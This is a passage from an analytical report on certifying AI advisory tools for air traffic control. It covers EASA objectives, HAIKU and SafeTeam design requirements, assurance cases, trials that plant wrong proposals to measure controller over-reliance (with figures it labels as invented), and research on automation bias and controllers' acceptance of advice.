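EASA wants explanations to help people judge a result and to build trust. One of its examples is an explanation given after an action "in order to reinforce trust". The two aims conflict when the result is wrong. A developer who judged explanations by how often controllers accepted the system's advice would choose ones that made bad advice more convincing too.

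If the conflict tool has dropped a third aircraft from its analysis, an explanation drawn from that analysis will omit it too. The controller might read a clear and accurate account of how the proposed turn separates the first two aircraft, and trust the proposal more than she would have without it. Developers should therefore judge explanations by whether people catch more wrong proposals with them than without them.

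Telling people what an automated system is about to do can also make them feel more in control and more accepting of the system, as Le Goff and colleagues found in an experiment cited by SafeTeam. But if a person can no longer change the outcome, these messages improve only her sense of control.

### One answer or several

A single recommendation is quicker to deal with than a set of options but leaves the person less to decide. Two of the HAIKU prototypes Kirwan describes handled this trade-off differently, partly because their users had different amounts of time.

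COMBI helps airline crews who can reach neither their destination nor their planned alternative. Finding another airport normally takes them 12 to 15 minutes. COMBI identifies up to three in less than a minute, and the crew can choose one, ask about the factors behind the selection, and change the system's priorities. Even if they spend four minutes comparing the options, they save at least seven. But the same error can affect all three options. If the database wrongly lists a suitable runway as too short, COMBI will leave out that airport, so the crew must also be able to add an airport themselves.

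The tower assistant, ISA, proposes one sequence with a one-line explanation, such as that an approaching aircraft is too fast. Controllers cannot change ISA's parameters. The short explanation is reasonable because controllers have little time to accept or reject a change, and Kirwan reports that it is usually enough. But if a controller does nothing, ISA soon puts the new sequence into effect. In an early trial, Kirwan and colleagues found that some participants missed the arrows that signal a change. A controller who misses them may let the new sequence take effect without knowing there was a decision to make.

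When time is short, a system could show one recommendation and keep the alternatives one click away. A system that acts unless the person objects should also have to confirm that the person has noticed the proposal.

### What HAIKU and SafeTeam add

Kirwan sets out 165 HAIKU requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system. Only 51 overlap with EASA's guidance. Many of the others concern staffing, training and well-being, but several deal directly with who decides.

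Most importantly, HAIKU asks directly whether the human makes the final decision after negotiating with the AI. Under HF-27, EASA lists disputes over decision-making authority among the errors to expect, but notes only that a Level 2B system can argue for its preferred outcome. HAIKU also asks whether a person can refuse a task the AI assigns, and whether she has enough information to take control safely if the AI hands it back unexpectedly.

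Other HAIKU requirements help people find out what an explanation has left out. End users should be able to see the data the system ignored as well as the data it used. They should also have enough displays independent of the AI to verify the true situation themselves. In the conflict tool, a plain radar picture would still show the third aircraft, and a list of excluded flights would show the controller where to look. A pilot could also use independent displays to check Proxima's diagnosis.

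The HAIKU requirements are questions that the design teams help answer. A review of a cockpit assistant for startled pilots produced useful criticism, raising 27 issues for its designers to consider. But the teams could also answer generously. They said the human was still in charge in all three main prototypes, even though one of them, ISA, acts when the controller does nothing. A better question would be which decisions take effect without anyone's approval.

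SafeTeam has a much shorter list of seven design principles, which cover common goals, shared status and intentions, directability, shared situation awareness, workload, trust and ethics. The principles are based on three requirements from Coactive Design, a method that Johnson and colleagues developed for people and machines whose tasks depend on each other. For each task, designers establish who needs to observe what, who needs to predict what, and how the person and the machine can direct each other.

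| Requirement | What the controller needs from the conflict tool | Closest EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see what the tool is doing, which data it has and whether it is still working | HF-02, HF-03, HF-31 |
| Predictability | To know what it will do next, and when | EXP-15 in part |
| Directability | To change its plan or priorities, as well as stop it | HF-05, HF-09 |

Predictability is the clearest addition. EASA mentions it as a reason people trust a system but gives it no separate objective in this part of the guidance. A controller who knows that the tool always resolves the nearest conflict first can plan around it. If the order seems arbitrary, she has to keep watching the tool, even when every resolution is sound.

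Directability also gives the controller more control than an override does. If she can tell the tool to avoid turns towards a storm, that one decision improves the next twenty proposals. With only an override, she would have to reject each bad one.

SafeTeam wrote its method for developers with little knowledge of human factors, aiming for 80% of the benefit with 20% of the effort. The project had not tested the final version when it published it, so whether the method meets that goal is unknown. Its most useful step may be to compare the work before and after automation. Developers list the tasks people do now, mark the ones the system will take over, and look for later decisions that depend on them. For example, a controller who works out the paths of aircraft herself builds up a picture of the traffic as she does so. When the conflict tool predicts the paths for her, she no longer builds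 that picture, but she still needs it to judge a proposed turn. The tool therefore has to show her the predicted paths of all nearby aircraft along with its proposal.

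## How does a criterion become evidence that a regulator can accept?

To prove that a system meets a criterion, an applicant must first restate the criterion as a claim that a test could disprove. For example, "controllers do not over-rely on the conflict tool" is too vague to test, so the applicant might replace it with "controllers accept fewer than 1% of the tool's wrong proposals." EASA's guidance supplies many of the steps for turning a criterion into a testable claim, but the applicant has to write the claim.

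### From question to requirement

The table shows how EASA's 2024 concept paper addresses over-reliance. The last column gives examples of what the developer and the service provider might write for the conflict tool.

| Step | EASA's reference | For the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Question | G1.c | Could controllers come to accept proposals without checking them? |
| Objective | ET-02 | The tool does not create over-reliance |
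| Means of compliance | Test of oversight under ET-02 | Controllers can tell wrong proposals from sound ones |
| Assumptions about use | CO-01, CO-04 | Licensed controllers, one sector, at most 14 flights at a time |
| Requirement | DA-02, DA-07 | Each proposal appears at least 75 seconds before the aircraft would come within 5 miles |
| Check of the software | DA-10, IMP-08 to IMP-11 | Proposals are accurate, stable and on time |
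| Training | ORG-07, ORG-08 | Controllers practise with wrong proposals |
| Monitoring in service | SA-02, SA-03, EXP-09, ORG-03 | The provider logs responses and retests controllers |

The chain is weakest between the requirement and the test. DA-02 concerns requirements for the learned component, and an engineer can check from the software whether a proposal appears 75 seconds ahead. But the number of wrong proposals a controller will accept also depends on the controller, so it can't be checked from the software alone. The applicant has to set a limit on that number for the controller and the tool together, and test it with controllers.

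The implementation objectives, IMP-01 to IMP-12, do not include such a test. Under IMP-09, the applicant verifies the stability of the inference model, which is the version of the trained model that runs in service. A stable model gives nearly the same output when its input changes slightly. This helps the controller, since she can hardly check a proposal that flips from a right turn to a left turn with every radar update. But a stable model can still be wrong, and IMP-09 does not test the tool with a controller using it, so meeting this objective does not prove oversight.

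Developers can start testing with people before the product is finished. In *HUCAN*, a European research project on air traffic management, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues matched 15 assessment methods to stages of development. They rate a design partly on a scale of "human readiness", meaning how ready it is for the people who will use it. Usability tests begin at level 3 and human-in-the-loop simulations at level 5.

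Alongside those simulations, they list the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. This method would be worth using sooner to test for over-reliance, because the hidden person can send wrong proposals before anyone has trained a model, while the designer can still change when and how proposals appear. Lanzi and colleagues warn that applying certification rules late can force an expensive redesign or end a project.

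### A test with twenty wrong proposals

The figures in this example are invented. One in every 1,000 turns that the conflict tool proposes is wrong, and the safety assessment allows one wrong instruction in every 100,000. Controllers may therefore accept at most one in every 100 of the tool's wrong proposals.

The developer runs a simulator trial in which the tool gives 200 pieces of advice, 20 of them deliberately wrong. Each error copies a failure identified in the safety assessment, such as a third aircraft missing from the analysis or an outdated flight plan. The controllers know the tool makes mistakes, but not how often.

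| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong advice | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| All advice | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The controllers overrode 20 of the 200 proposals, the same number as were wrong. Perfect oversight would produce the same totals, but nine of these overrides rejected sound advice, and the controllers accepted nine of the 20 wrong proposals (45%). A group that rejected every tenth proposal without reading it would also record 20 overrides, but would catch only about two of the errors. Override counts are therefore weak evidence of good oversight unless someone knows which proposals were wrong.

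The 45% is a rough figure because it comes from only 20 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 68%, but the tool still fails because the whole interval is far above 1%.

Some of the nine mistakes might have happened without the tool. To find out, the developer gives the same 20 conflicts to comparable controllers who receive no advice, and they choose the same wrong action in 2 of them. The advice therefore raises the error rate from 10% to 45%, a difference of 35 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly 7 to 57 points. The developer can't reasonably blame the result on difficult conflicts alone.

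A regulator should also ask how controllers handle the other 180 conflicts without the tool's advice. The tool might prevent more mistakes in those conflicts than it causes in the 20 where its proposal is wrong, especially since wrong proposals would be much rarer in real operations.

The designer learns more from the trial if it varies the time available. For example, if the controllers accepted one of ten wrong proposals that appeared with 140 seconds left, but eight of ten that appeared with 40 seconds left, the remedy would be to show proposals earlier.

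### What controllers do after an override

An override helps only if the controller replaces the proposal with something better. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework for human oversight, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways of achieving this:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
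- **Error detection:** the person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** the person relies on good output and corrects bad output, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

The invented trial measures error detection, at 11 out of 20. It cannot show synergy, because the table doesn't record what the controllers did after each override. The tool alone got 180 cases right. The controllers and the tool together got 191 right if all 20 overrides led to good instructions, but only 171 if all 20 led to bad ones, which would mean the human check made things worse. The developer has to score the replacement instructions as well as count the overrides.

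### How many wrong proposals a passing test needs

Showing that a tool passes takes far more data than showing that this one fails. If controllers accepted exactly 1% of wrong proposals, the chance that they would accept none out of *n* independent ones would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the developer therefore needs 299 wrong proposals with no acceptances, or 473 with one.

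These numbers are valid only if the answers are independent, but a controller who misses one wrong proposal is more likely to miss another. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers from each controller and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If 30 controllers each judge ten wrong proposals and the correlation is 0.2, the 300 answers are worth about 107 independent ones. With no acceptances, they would support an upper limit of about 2.8% on the rate, which does not meet the target. Testing more controllers is better than giving each one more proposals.

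The trial also makes errors more common than they are at work, with one in 10 pieces of advice wrong instead of one in 1,000. At the natural rate, the developer would need about 299,000 pieces of advice to collect 299 wrong ones, which would take nearly 15,000 hours in the simulator at 20 an hour. Any practical trial will therefore have a higher error rate than real work, and controllers will probably be more alert than they would be after months of sound advice. The applicant should state the error rate used, and the regulator should treat a pass as an optimistic estimate of performance in service.

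### Training and monitoring

Once the tool is in service, the evidence has to come from the organisation that uses it. EASA wants awareness training for everyone involved, including instructors, examiners, inspectors and top management. Including managers makes sense because they decide how many controllers are on shift. Attendance records show only that people took the course. To find out whether the training reduced over-reliance, the provider could test controllers with wrong proposals before the course and again some months later.

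Monitoring checks whether the design assumptions still hold. For this, the applicant decides in advance which data to record (SA-02) and sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods (SA-03). EXP-09 covers the means to record how the system and its end user interact. Halldale quotes EASA as saying the proposed rules will also require measurable performance indicators and traceable records.

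For example, the designer of the conflict tool assumed that a controller takes 15 seconds to read an explanation. The provider could investigate if the typical time from proposal to acceptance fell below 5 seconds over a month. This might mean that controllers had stopped checking, or that they had become quicker at it. The provider couldn't tell which from a log, so it would have to retest the controllers with wrong proposals in a simulator, because planting them in live traffic would be irresponsible.

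Controllers may notice changes that don't show up in the logs. Under ORG-05, the organisation sets up a way for end users and others to report vulnerabilities, risks or bias, and under ORG-04 it sets up an ethics review board. A controller's report that she no longer looks at the other aircraft before accepting a turn would be valuable evidence, as long as making the report doesn't put her licence at risk.

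*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three layers of oversight, which help to show who should act on this evidence. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as the controller does. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system, the task or the organisation. Supervisors and engineers do this in the framework's air traffic example. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts, for instance by ordering the developer to retrain the model.

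The controller cannot calculate her own rate of wrong acceptances, and the engineer who can calculate it isn't there to stop a bad turn, so an applicant who offers evidence about only one layer leaves a gap. The framework warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The controller would be in this position if the provider held her responsible for wrong turns but never acted on what it could learn from its own logs.

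A backup system does not remove the need for this evidence. EASA lets applicants add safety risk mitigation, such as an independent monitor that disables the tool and hands over to a conventional safety net. This can make up for gaps in explainability and in the checks on the learned model, but not for gaps in the safety, security and ethics assessments, so adding a collision alarm would not compensate for failing to meet ET-02.

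### Two measures of how much to demand

The AI level determines which of EASA's objectives apply. Some apply from Level 1A upwards, others from 1B or 2A, and a few only at 2B. The assurance level determines how strictly they apply. At the strictest setting, the applicant must satisfy an objective "with independence", which in aviation normally means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. At the middle setting, the applicant must satisfy the objective but does not need that check. At the most lenient setting, the applicant may choose whether to satisfy it.

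EASA describes a system's level and its criticality as largely independent and notes that even a Level 1A system could be safety-critical. A display that predicts aircraft paths only informs the controller, but if it omitted an aircraft, she could turn another one into its path. Greater criticality would tighten the demands on such a tool's software, but the human factors objectives start at Level 2, so the checks on how people use it could remain rather light.

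The assurance level can also depend on an untested assumption about the person using the system. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small neural network by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins classified it at level D, the lowest level with assurance objectives, because it only gives advice and the pilot is always in the loop. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how to show that the network met the regulations, and recorded the method in an "issue paper", a document for settling new questions in a particular project.

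In this case, a regulator agreed on what evidence a learned system needs. The white paper that began the process covered the network's design, intended use, training and performance test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no test of how often pilots accept a bad altitude. The omission is probably reasonable for this product, since pilots in cruise usually have time to think and need a controller's clearance before changing altitude.

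The same reasoning would be dangerous for the conflict tool. If the safety assessors assume that controllers catch 99% of wrong proposals, they expect one wrong instruction per 100,000 proposals. If controllers accept 45% of the wrong proposals, as in the invented trial, the rate is about one per 2,200. The untested assumption that the controller is in charge would have lowered the required evidence. A regulator should ask for a trial that includes wrong proposals before letting an applicant count the controller as a safeguard.

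### The ceilings on criticality

EASA initially refuses learned components at levels A and B on board and levels 1 and 2 in air traffic management software. It says that it has little experience with the guidance in operation and that, for some difficult objectives, it has no means of compliance at the highest levels of criticality.

EASA's limits on learned components are stricter for controllers' tools than for pilots'. Its table puts level C for onboard systems in the same column as level 2 for air traffic management software, but EASA would accept a learned component at level C and refuse one at level 2. EASA does not explain the difference.

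EASA also doesn't allow applicants to reduce the assurance level of items within the learned part of a system. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, an applicant can't claim a lower level just because the learned part sits inside a larger system. But an applicant can still argue earlier, when assessors rate the severity of a failure, that the controller would catch the error. If that argument moved the conflict tool from level 2 to level 3, the tool would drop below the ceiling and become eligible for approval. Applicants therefore have a strong commercial reason to overstate human oversight.

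Proposed Issue 3 appears to relax the rule on reductions, but there is no clear sign that it changes the criticality limits. EASA's announcement mentions new techniques and Level 3 systems but does not discuss those limits. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal introduces a "net safety benefit", under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. An EASA governance board would decide whether to allow the reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a fixed minimum. The essay also mentions strict criticality limits for off-the-shelf models such as large language models, so some limits remain.

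The idea is sensible, because certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might do when it fails and ignored the accidents it might prevent. But the benefit has to be measured in trials of people using the tool. A model that solves conflicts better than controllers do may bring little benefit if they override its good suggestions and accept its wrong ones. The proposal also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real traffic to gather data. If controllers don't see the system's output, the data can show how often it is wrong but not how often they would notice.

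The proposed rules use a different scale of assurance levels, which 120magl reports as AL2 to AL6. The 2024 concept paper also has a general scale, from AL1 to AL5. The blog's example of an automated taxiing system at AL3 therefore doesn't show that EASA has lifted its old limit on AL3.

### An assurance case for the controller's decision

An applicant with all this evidence still has to explain why it supports the conclusion. An assurance case is a structured way to do this. The applicant starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. The applicant also states the assumptions, which are conditions relied on but not proved within the case.

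The Alan Turing Institute's online assurance platform includes a case study called *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. It builds on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the institute, the University of Exeter and the UK air navigation service provider NATS. The project has trained an agent in simulation, by trial and error, to recommend turns and changes of altitude. The case study describes a hypothetical next step, a supervised trial with live traffic in one sector of the London Area Control Centre. The controller could accept, modify or override any recommendation and would give all instructions to pilots by voice.

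The case study's main claim is that people can get the explanations they need. Controllers need to know why the agent recommends a particular turn now, engineers need to examine the model's internal workings, and regulators need evidence that relates to established standards. The network has only about 8,320 parameters, so an engineer could print them all out, but the printout wouldn't help a controller understand a recommendation.

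The agent learned from rewards for keeping aircraft apart, following planned routes and avoiding excessive instructions. If the rewards gave too little weight to a rare danger, the agent would be consistently wrong, and even a faithful explanation of its behaviour might not reveal this. The case study raises this problem, which is a good reason to have controllers judge the agent's recommendations against their own standards.

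The case study states, as a condition of the trial, that the controller "is always in command". It does not treat this as a claim that needs proof, although it warns that even an advisory system can gradually turn a controller into a passive monitor. If the main claim were that the controller remains the decision-maker, the applicant would need different evidence.

For the conflict tool, that claim could read: "With up to 14 flights and normal staffing, the controller remains the decision-maker in every conflict for which the tool proposes a turn." It needs at least five supporting claims.

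| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| No turn happens unless she gives the instruction | Inspection of the design and attempts to make the tool transmit | A software path that sends a turn |
| She has time to replace a proposal | Measured response times in the busiest traffic allowed | Proposals that regularly appear less than 75 seconds ahead |
| She can recognise a wrong proposal | Trial with planted errors, plus a group without advice | Controllers accept 1% or more of the errors |
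| She has another workable option | Replays of recorded traffic that count the safe solutions left | Many conflicts in which only the tool's turn would work |
| These conditions last | Logs, controllers' reports and repeated trials | Checking declines after months of use |

In this argument, the first four claims cover formal authority and the effective ability to decide, and the fifth extends them to the years after approval. All five are necessary, so strong evidence for one cannot compensate for weak evidence for another. In the invented trial, the controllers accept 45% of the errors, which defeats the third claim and therefore the whole case, even if the other four claims are sound.

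The assumptions matter just as much. This case assumes that staffing stays the same, the radar data is complete, and people behave in the simulator roughly as they do at work. According to the case study, live data can be late or missing without any obvious sign to the controller or the agent. The applicant should name someone to check each assumption and say what happens if it stops being true. For example, if the provider cuts the number of controllers on shift, it should have to repeat the second and third tests.

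### Evidence about the whole workplace

An assurance case can be well argued and still describe the workplace inaccurately. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects from a safety assurance programme at the University of York and found that only one had used a method for studying the wider work system. Researchers on that project, about AI for ambulance calls, used observations and interviews to examine the people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and outside influences.

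Researchers on another project predicted whether drivers could take back control of an automated car, and called their framework human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagreed with that label because the project had studied the driver and the AI, and had involved users in its evaluation, but had not studied the wider system around them. By Preston and colleagues' standard, a trial with one controller, one screen and one tool would also be too narrow.

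A controller may work with a colleague who plans the traffic entering the sector. If the conflict tool changes a flight's route, that colleague may have to renegotiate with the next sector, and the phone call may come just as the tool's next proposal appears. On a night shift, one person may do both jobs. A trial that left out these conditions could produce an excellent acceptance rate that would not hold in actual operations.

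Preston and colleagues had only begun to develop a framework, so an applicant can't yet use their work as a complete method. They also judged the projects afterwards, and their belief that a broader study would have helped is plausible but untested. Still, 21 out of 22 is a striking result for a programme devoted to safety assurance, and regulators should expect the same omission in commercial applications.

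The regulator also has to decide how far to trust tests that the applicant designed. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities consider what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Planted errors are a good candidate for independent assessment, because a developer who knows all the wrong proposals can adjust the display until controllers catch those specific errors. The authority could keep its own set of errors and use it only in the final trial, with controllers who had not helped to design the tool.

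Before a live trial starts, someone also needs the power to end it. The case study notes that there is no precedent for setting limits on a trial of this kind, and it leaves open who could stop one and on what grounds. The provider could write a stopping rule into the assurance case, such as suspending the tool if controllers accept more than an agreed number of wrong proposals in a monthly simulator session. Agreeing on that number beforehand matters because, after a year of investment and smooth operation, managers will find it easy to explain away a bad month.

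## What happens to human judgement when a machine advises or acts?

In laboratory and flight simulator experiments, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who work with an automated aid usually do better than unaided people when the aid is right, and worse when it is wrong or silent. Most of these experiments used conventional automation, and many used people who had never flown an aircraft or controlled air traffic, so they are better evidence of how people respond to machines in general than of what a controller would do with the AI conflict tool.

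In one real experiment, people followed 65% of the wrong instructions they received, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted those instructions. That is a higher rate than in the invented trial, where controllers accepted nine of 20 wrong proposals (45%).

### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that gave 80 students a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

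The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six, it did not report the problem, so a student who relied on it could miss the problem too, which is called an omission error. On the other six, it gave a wrong instruction. Following such an instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is a commission error.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
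| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, and students without it missed 3% of the same events. Only one student in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all six.

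These students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of the events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average they put each figure at 81 or 82%. Of the 40 students, 37 remembered that the aid was not completely reliable. Evidently, knowing that a machine makes mistakes is not enough to make people check it. This suggests that a manufacturer may not satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual.

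The aid still raised the total score. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about twice the harm of a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have increased the total harm.

Approved equipment should fail far less often than this aid did. Suppose the aid failed once in 1,000 events and the students behaved the same way. A mistake made when the aid failed would then have to be about 250 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake to cancel the benefit. It could be that harmful in air traffic control, if an ordinary mistake causes a short delay and a mistake during a failure causes a collision. The students would probably also check less if the aid failed so rarely.

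The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and missing a gauge would not have endangered anyone. Pilots have more training and more to lose, so one might expect them to check more carefully.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. One flight event was a false warning of an engine fire. A pilot who acted on the warning alone would have shut down a working engine.

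When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" seeing cues they would have expected but that were not there. This weakens any evidence that depends on asking people whether they checked. A controller could sincerely report that she had looked at the third aircraft before accepting a turn, when she had only assumed it was clear. To check her account, a provider would have to compare it with a recording of what was on her screen and, ideally, where she looked.

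Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the results. A sense of responsibility may make pilots check, or careful pilots may tend both to check and to feel responsible. The experiment therefore gives a service provider no reason to think that telling controllers they are accountable will make them check the conflict tool.

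Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A controller handling eleven other flights is in that position, and she has reason to look elsewhere because the conflict tool is nearly always right.

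Their conclusion counts against EASA's answer to G1.c, which relies on training and in-service monitoring to prevent over-reliance, though it does not show that all training is useless. Training that lets people experience the automation failing is more promising than a lecture, since other researchers have found that it changes how people use the automation afterwards. The provider would still have to test whether the training worked.

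### More automation, harder recovery

The experiments described so far compare having an aid with having none, but designers more often have to choose how much to automate. Johnson (2025), writing about factories and other industrial work, takes the main evidence on this question from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It combined 18 experiments from several fields, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or took on a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

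Within each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by score, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1, where every step up in automation brings a lower score, to +1, where every step brings a higher one.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
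|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally went with better routine work and somewhat lower workload, but also with worse awareness and recovery. The method uses ranks, so it shows the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size. For example, a correlation of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse.

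The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. But only two of the six seem to have measured recovery, so the −0.90 rests on little data. Onnasch and colleagues still give a plausible explanation, which is that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the situation, and they keep that understanding when the automation stops.

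EASA draws the same line between Levels 1A and 1B, but its human factors objectives start only at Level 2. The meta-analysis suggests that some should start at Level 1B, especially those on shared awareness and on who is handling each task, because the person's understanding may already be weaker at that level.

Onnasch and colleagues found no moderate level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, which is a reason to be wary of a designer who claims to have solved the problem by keeping the controller "partly involved". The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern.

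Their measure of recovery covers only complete failures of the automation, where the person has to do the task by hand. A controller would know she had to take over if the conflict tool's screen went blank, but she might not know that anything had failed if it proposed a wrong turn. The result is therefore better evidence for criteria on handover and practice than for criteria on spotting bad advice.

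Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can predict performance in complex work from the level of automation. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that the behaviour of complex systems is essentially unpredictable because it emerges from so many interactions. Their doubt is reasonable, because 14 of the 18 experiments included students and only three used experts. The practical answer is to use the AI level to decide what to test, and then test the actual tool with the people who will use it.

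### How it feels when the machine decides

Psychologists can measure felt agency, the sense of having caused an outcome, without relying entirely on what people say. The interval between a movement and its effect seems shorter to people when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Researchers call this illusion intentional binding, and they treat a longer estimate of the interval as a sign of weaker felt agency.

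*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used it in a simple flight simulation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a flight and avoided other traffic. The system always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied who handled the remaining steps.

| Condition | Chooses the heading | Enters the heading | Presses the button to engage it |
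|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice and entry | System | System | Person |
| Fully automatic | System | System | System |

After each manoeuvre, a message indicated whether it had resolved the conflict. The message came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the engagement, and participants estimated the delay. They did this nine times in each condition, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres.

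The time estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step up in automation. The two measures were also strongly negatively correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), although each correlation used only four conditions. The effect on time estimates did not appear at the shortest delay.

In the first three conditions, participants pressed the same button at the end, but their sense of control fell when the system chose the heading and fell again when it also entered it. Felt agency in this task therefore depended on taking part in the decision as well as approving it. The fully automatic condition is harder to compare because nobody pressed a button, and participants timed the delay from a light and a sound.

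The participants' felt agency matched the real division of work, which makes it look more informative than a controller's report that she feels in charge. But this was an easy case because the conditions differed openly and each person tried all of them. Berberian and colleagues note that people often misjudge their control when the situation is ambiguous. A controller who accepts good proposals for a year sees no clear change from one day to the next.

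Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, leave open whether a stronger sense of control leads to better performance, and point out that few studies have examined felt agency in real-life settings. A regulator could use the measure to compare two designs for the conflict tool, but there is no good basis yet for setting a minimum score.

A designer who aimed only to increase users' sense of agency could miss a fall in performance. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues avoided this problem in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. Their two experiments on announcing a system's next action tested for gains in acceptance, control and performance together.

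### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People sometimes turn down good advice as well as showing automation bias. Pham, Ali and colleagues write in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that too much trust leads to automation bias and too little to under-use. Skitka's students who worked without the aid handled about 72 of the 88 ordinary events correctly, compared with 83 for those who had it, which gives a rough idea of how much worse people would do if they never used the aid.

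Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, studied whether 16 professional air traffic controllers would accept automated advice. According to *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), the controllers first solved a series of conflicts by hand, without knowing that the same conflict appeared four times. In a later session, a supposedly automated tool offered them either their own earlier solution or a colleague's, which was different but also safe.

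The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. They still rejected their own in about a quarter of cases. An obvious interpretation is that they were biased against machines, since they would presumably have defended the same solutions if they had recognised them as their own.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this explanation and two others in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. The other two were that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way, and that the display had not helped them understand the advice.

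To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, whatever the supposed source. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. The trial was too small to settle the matter. Even if the 20 answers were independent, one rejection would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 25%, the figure the researchers were trying to explain.

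Controllers' inconsistency is a better explanation for these rejections. They tended to repeat their general strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but Westin later found that they varied details such as the direction of the turn and the exact heading. Some of the "own solutions" in the first experiment were also averages of several attempts, not exact copies. A controller could therefore reject a proposal that matched her usual strategy because she would have turned the aircraft ten degrees further that day.

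Nine trainees tested the two displays. One showed at a glance which headings and speeds would cause a conflict, and the other made them scroll through the speeds. The trainees found the first display much better for understanding the advice, but it did not change how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 26 of 36 proposals, including 14 of 18 in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference too small to mean much.

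None of these rejections was necessarily a mistake. Westin and colleagues told participants that every proposal would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to look for alternatives. Rejecting a workable turn takes up a busy controller's time but does no harm if she replaces it with another that works. To show harmful under-use, researchers would have to measure what the controllers did next and find that their own solutions were worse or came too late.

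The experienced controllers' near-total acceptance is similarly ambiguous. Two respondents said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. They knew it would work, so accepting it may have been a sensible way to save effort. But their clicks recorded approval they did not feel, which is another reason not to treat an acceptance log as a record of controllers' judgement.

### Advice that imitates the controller

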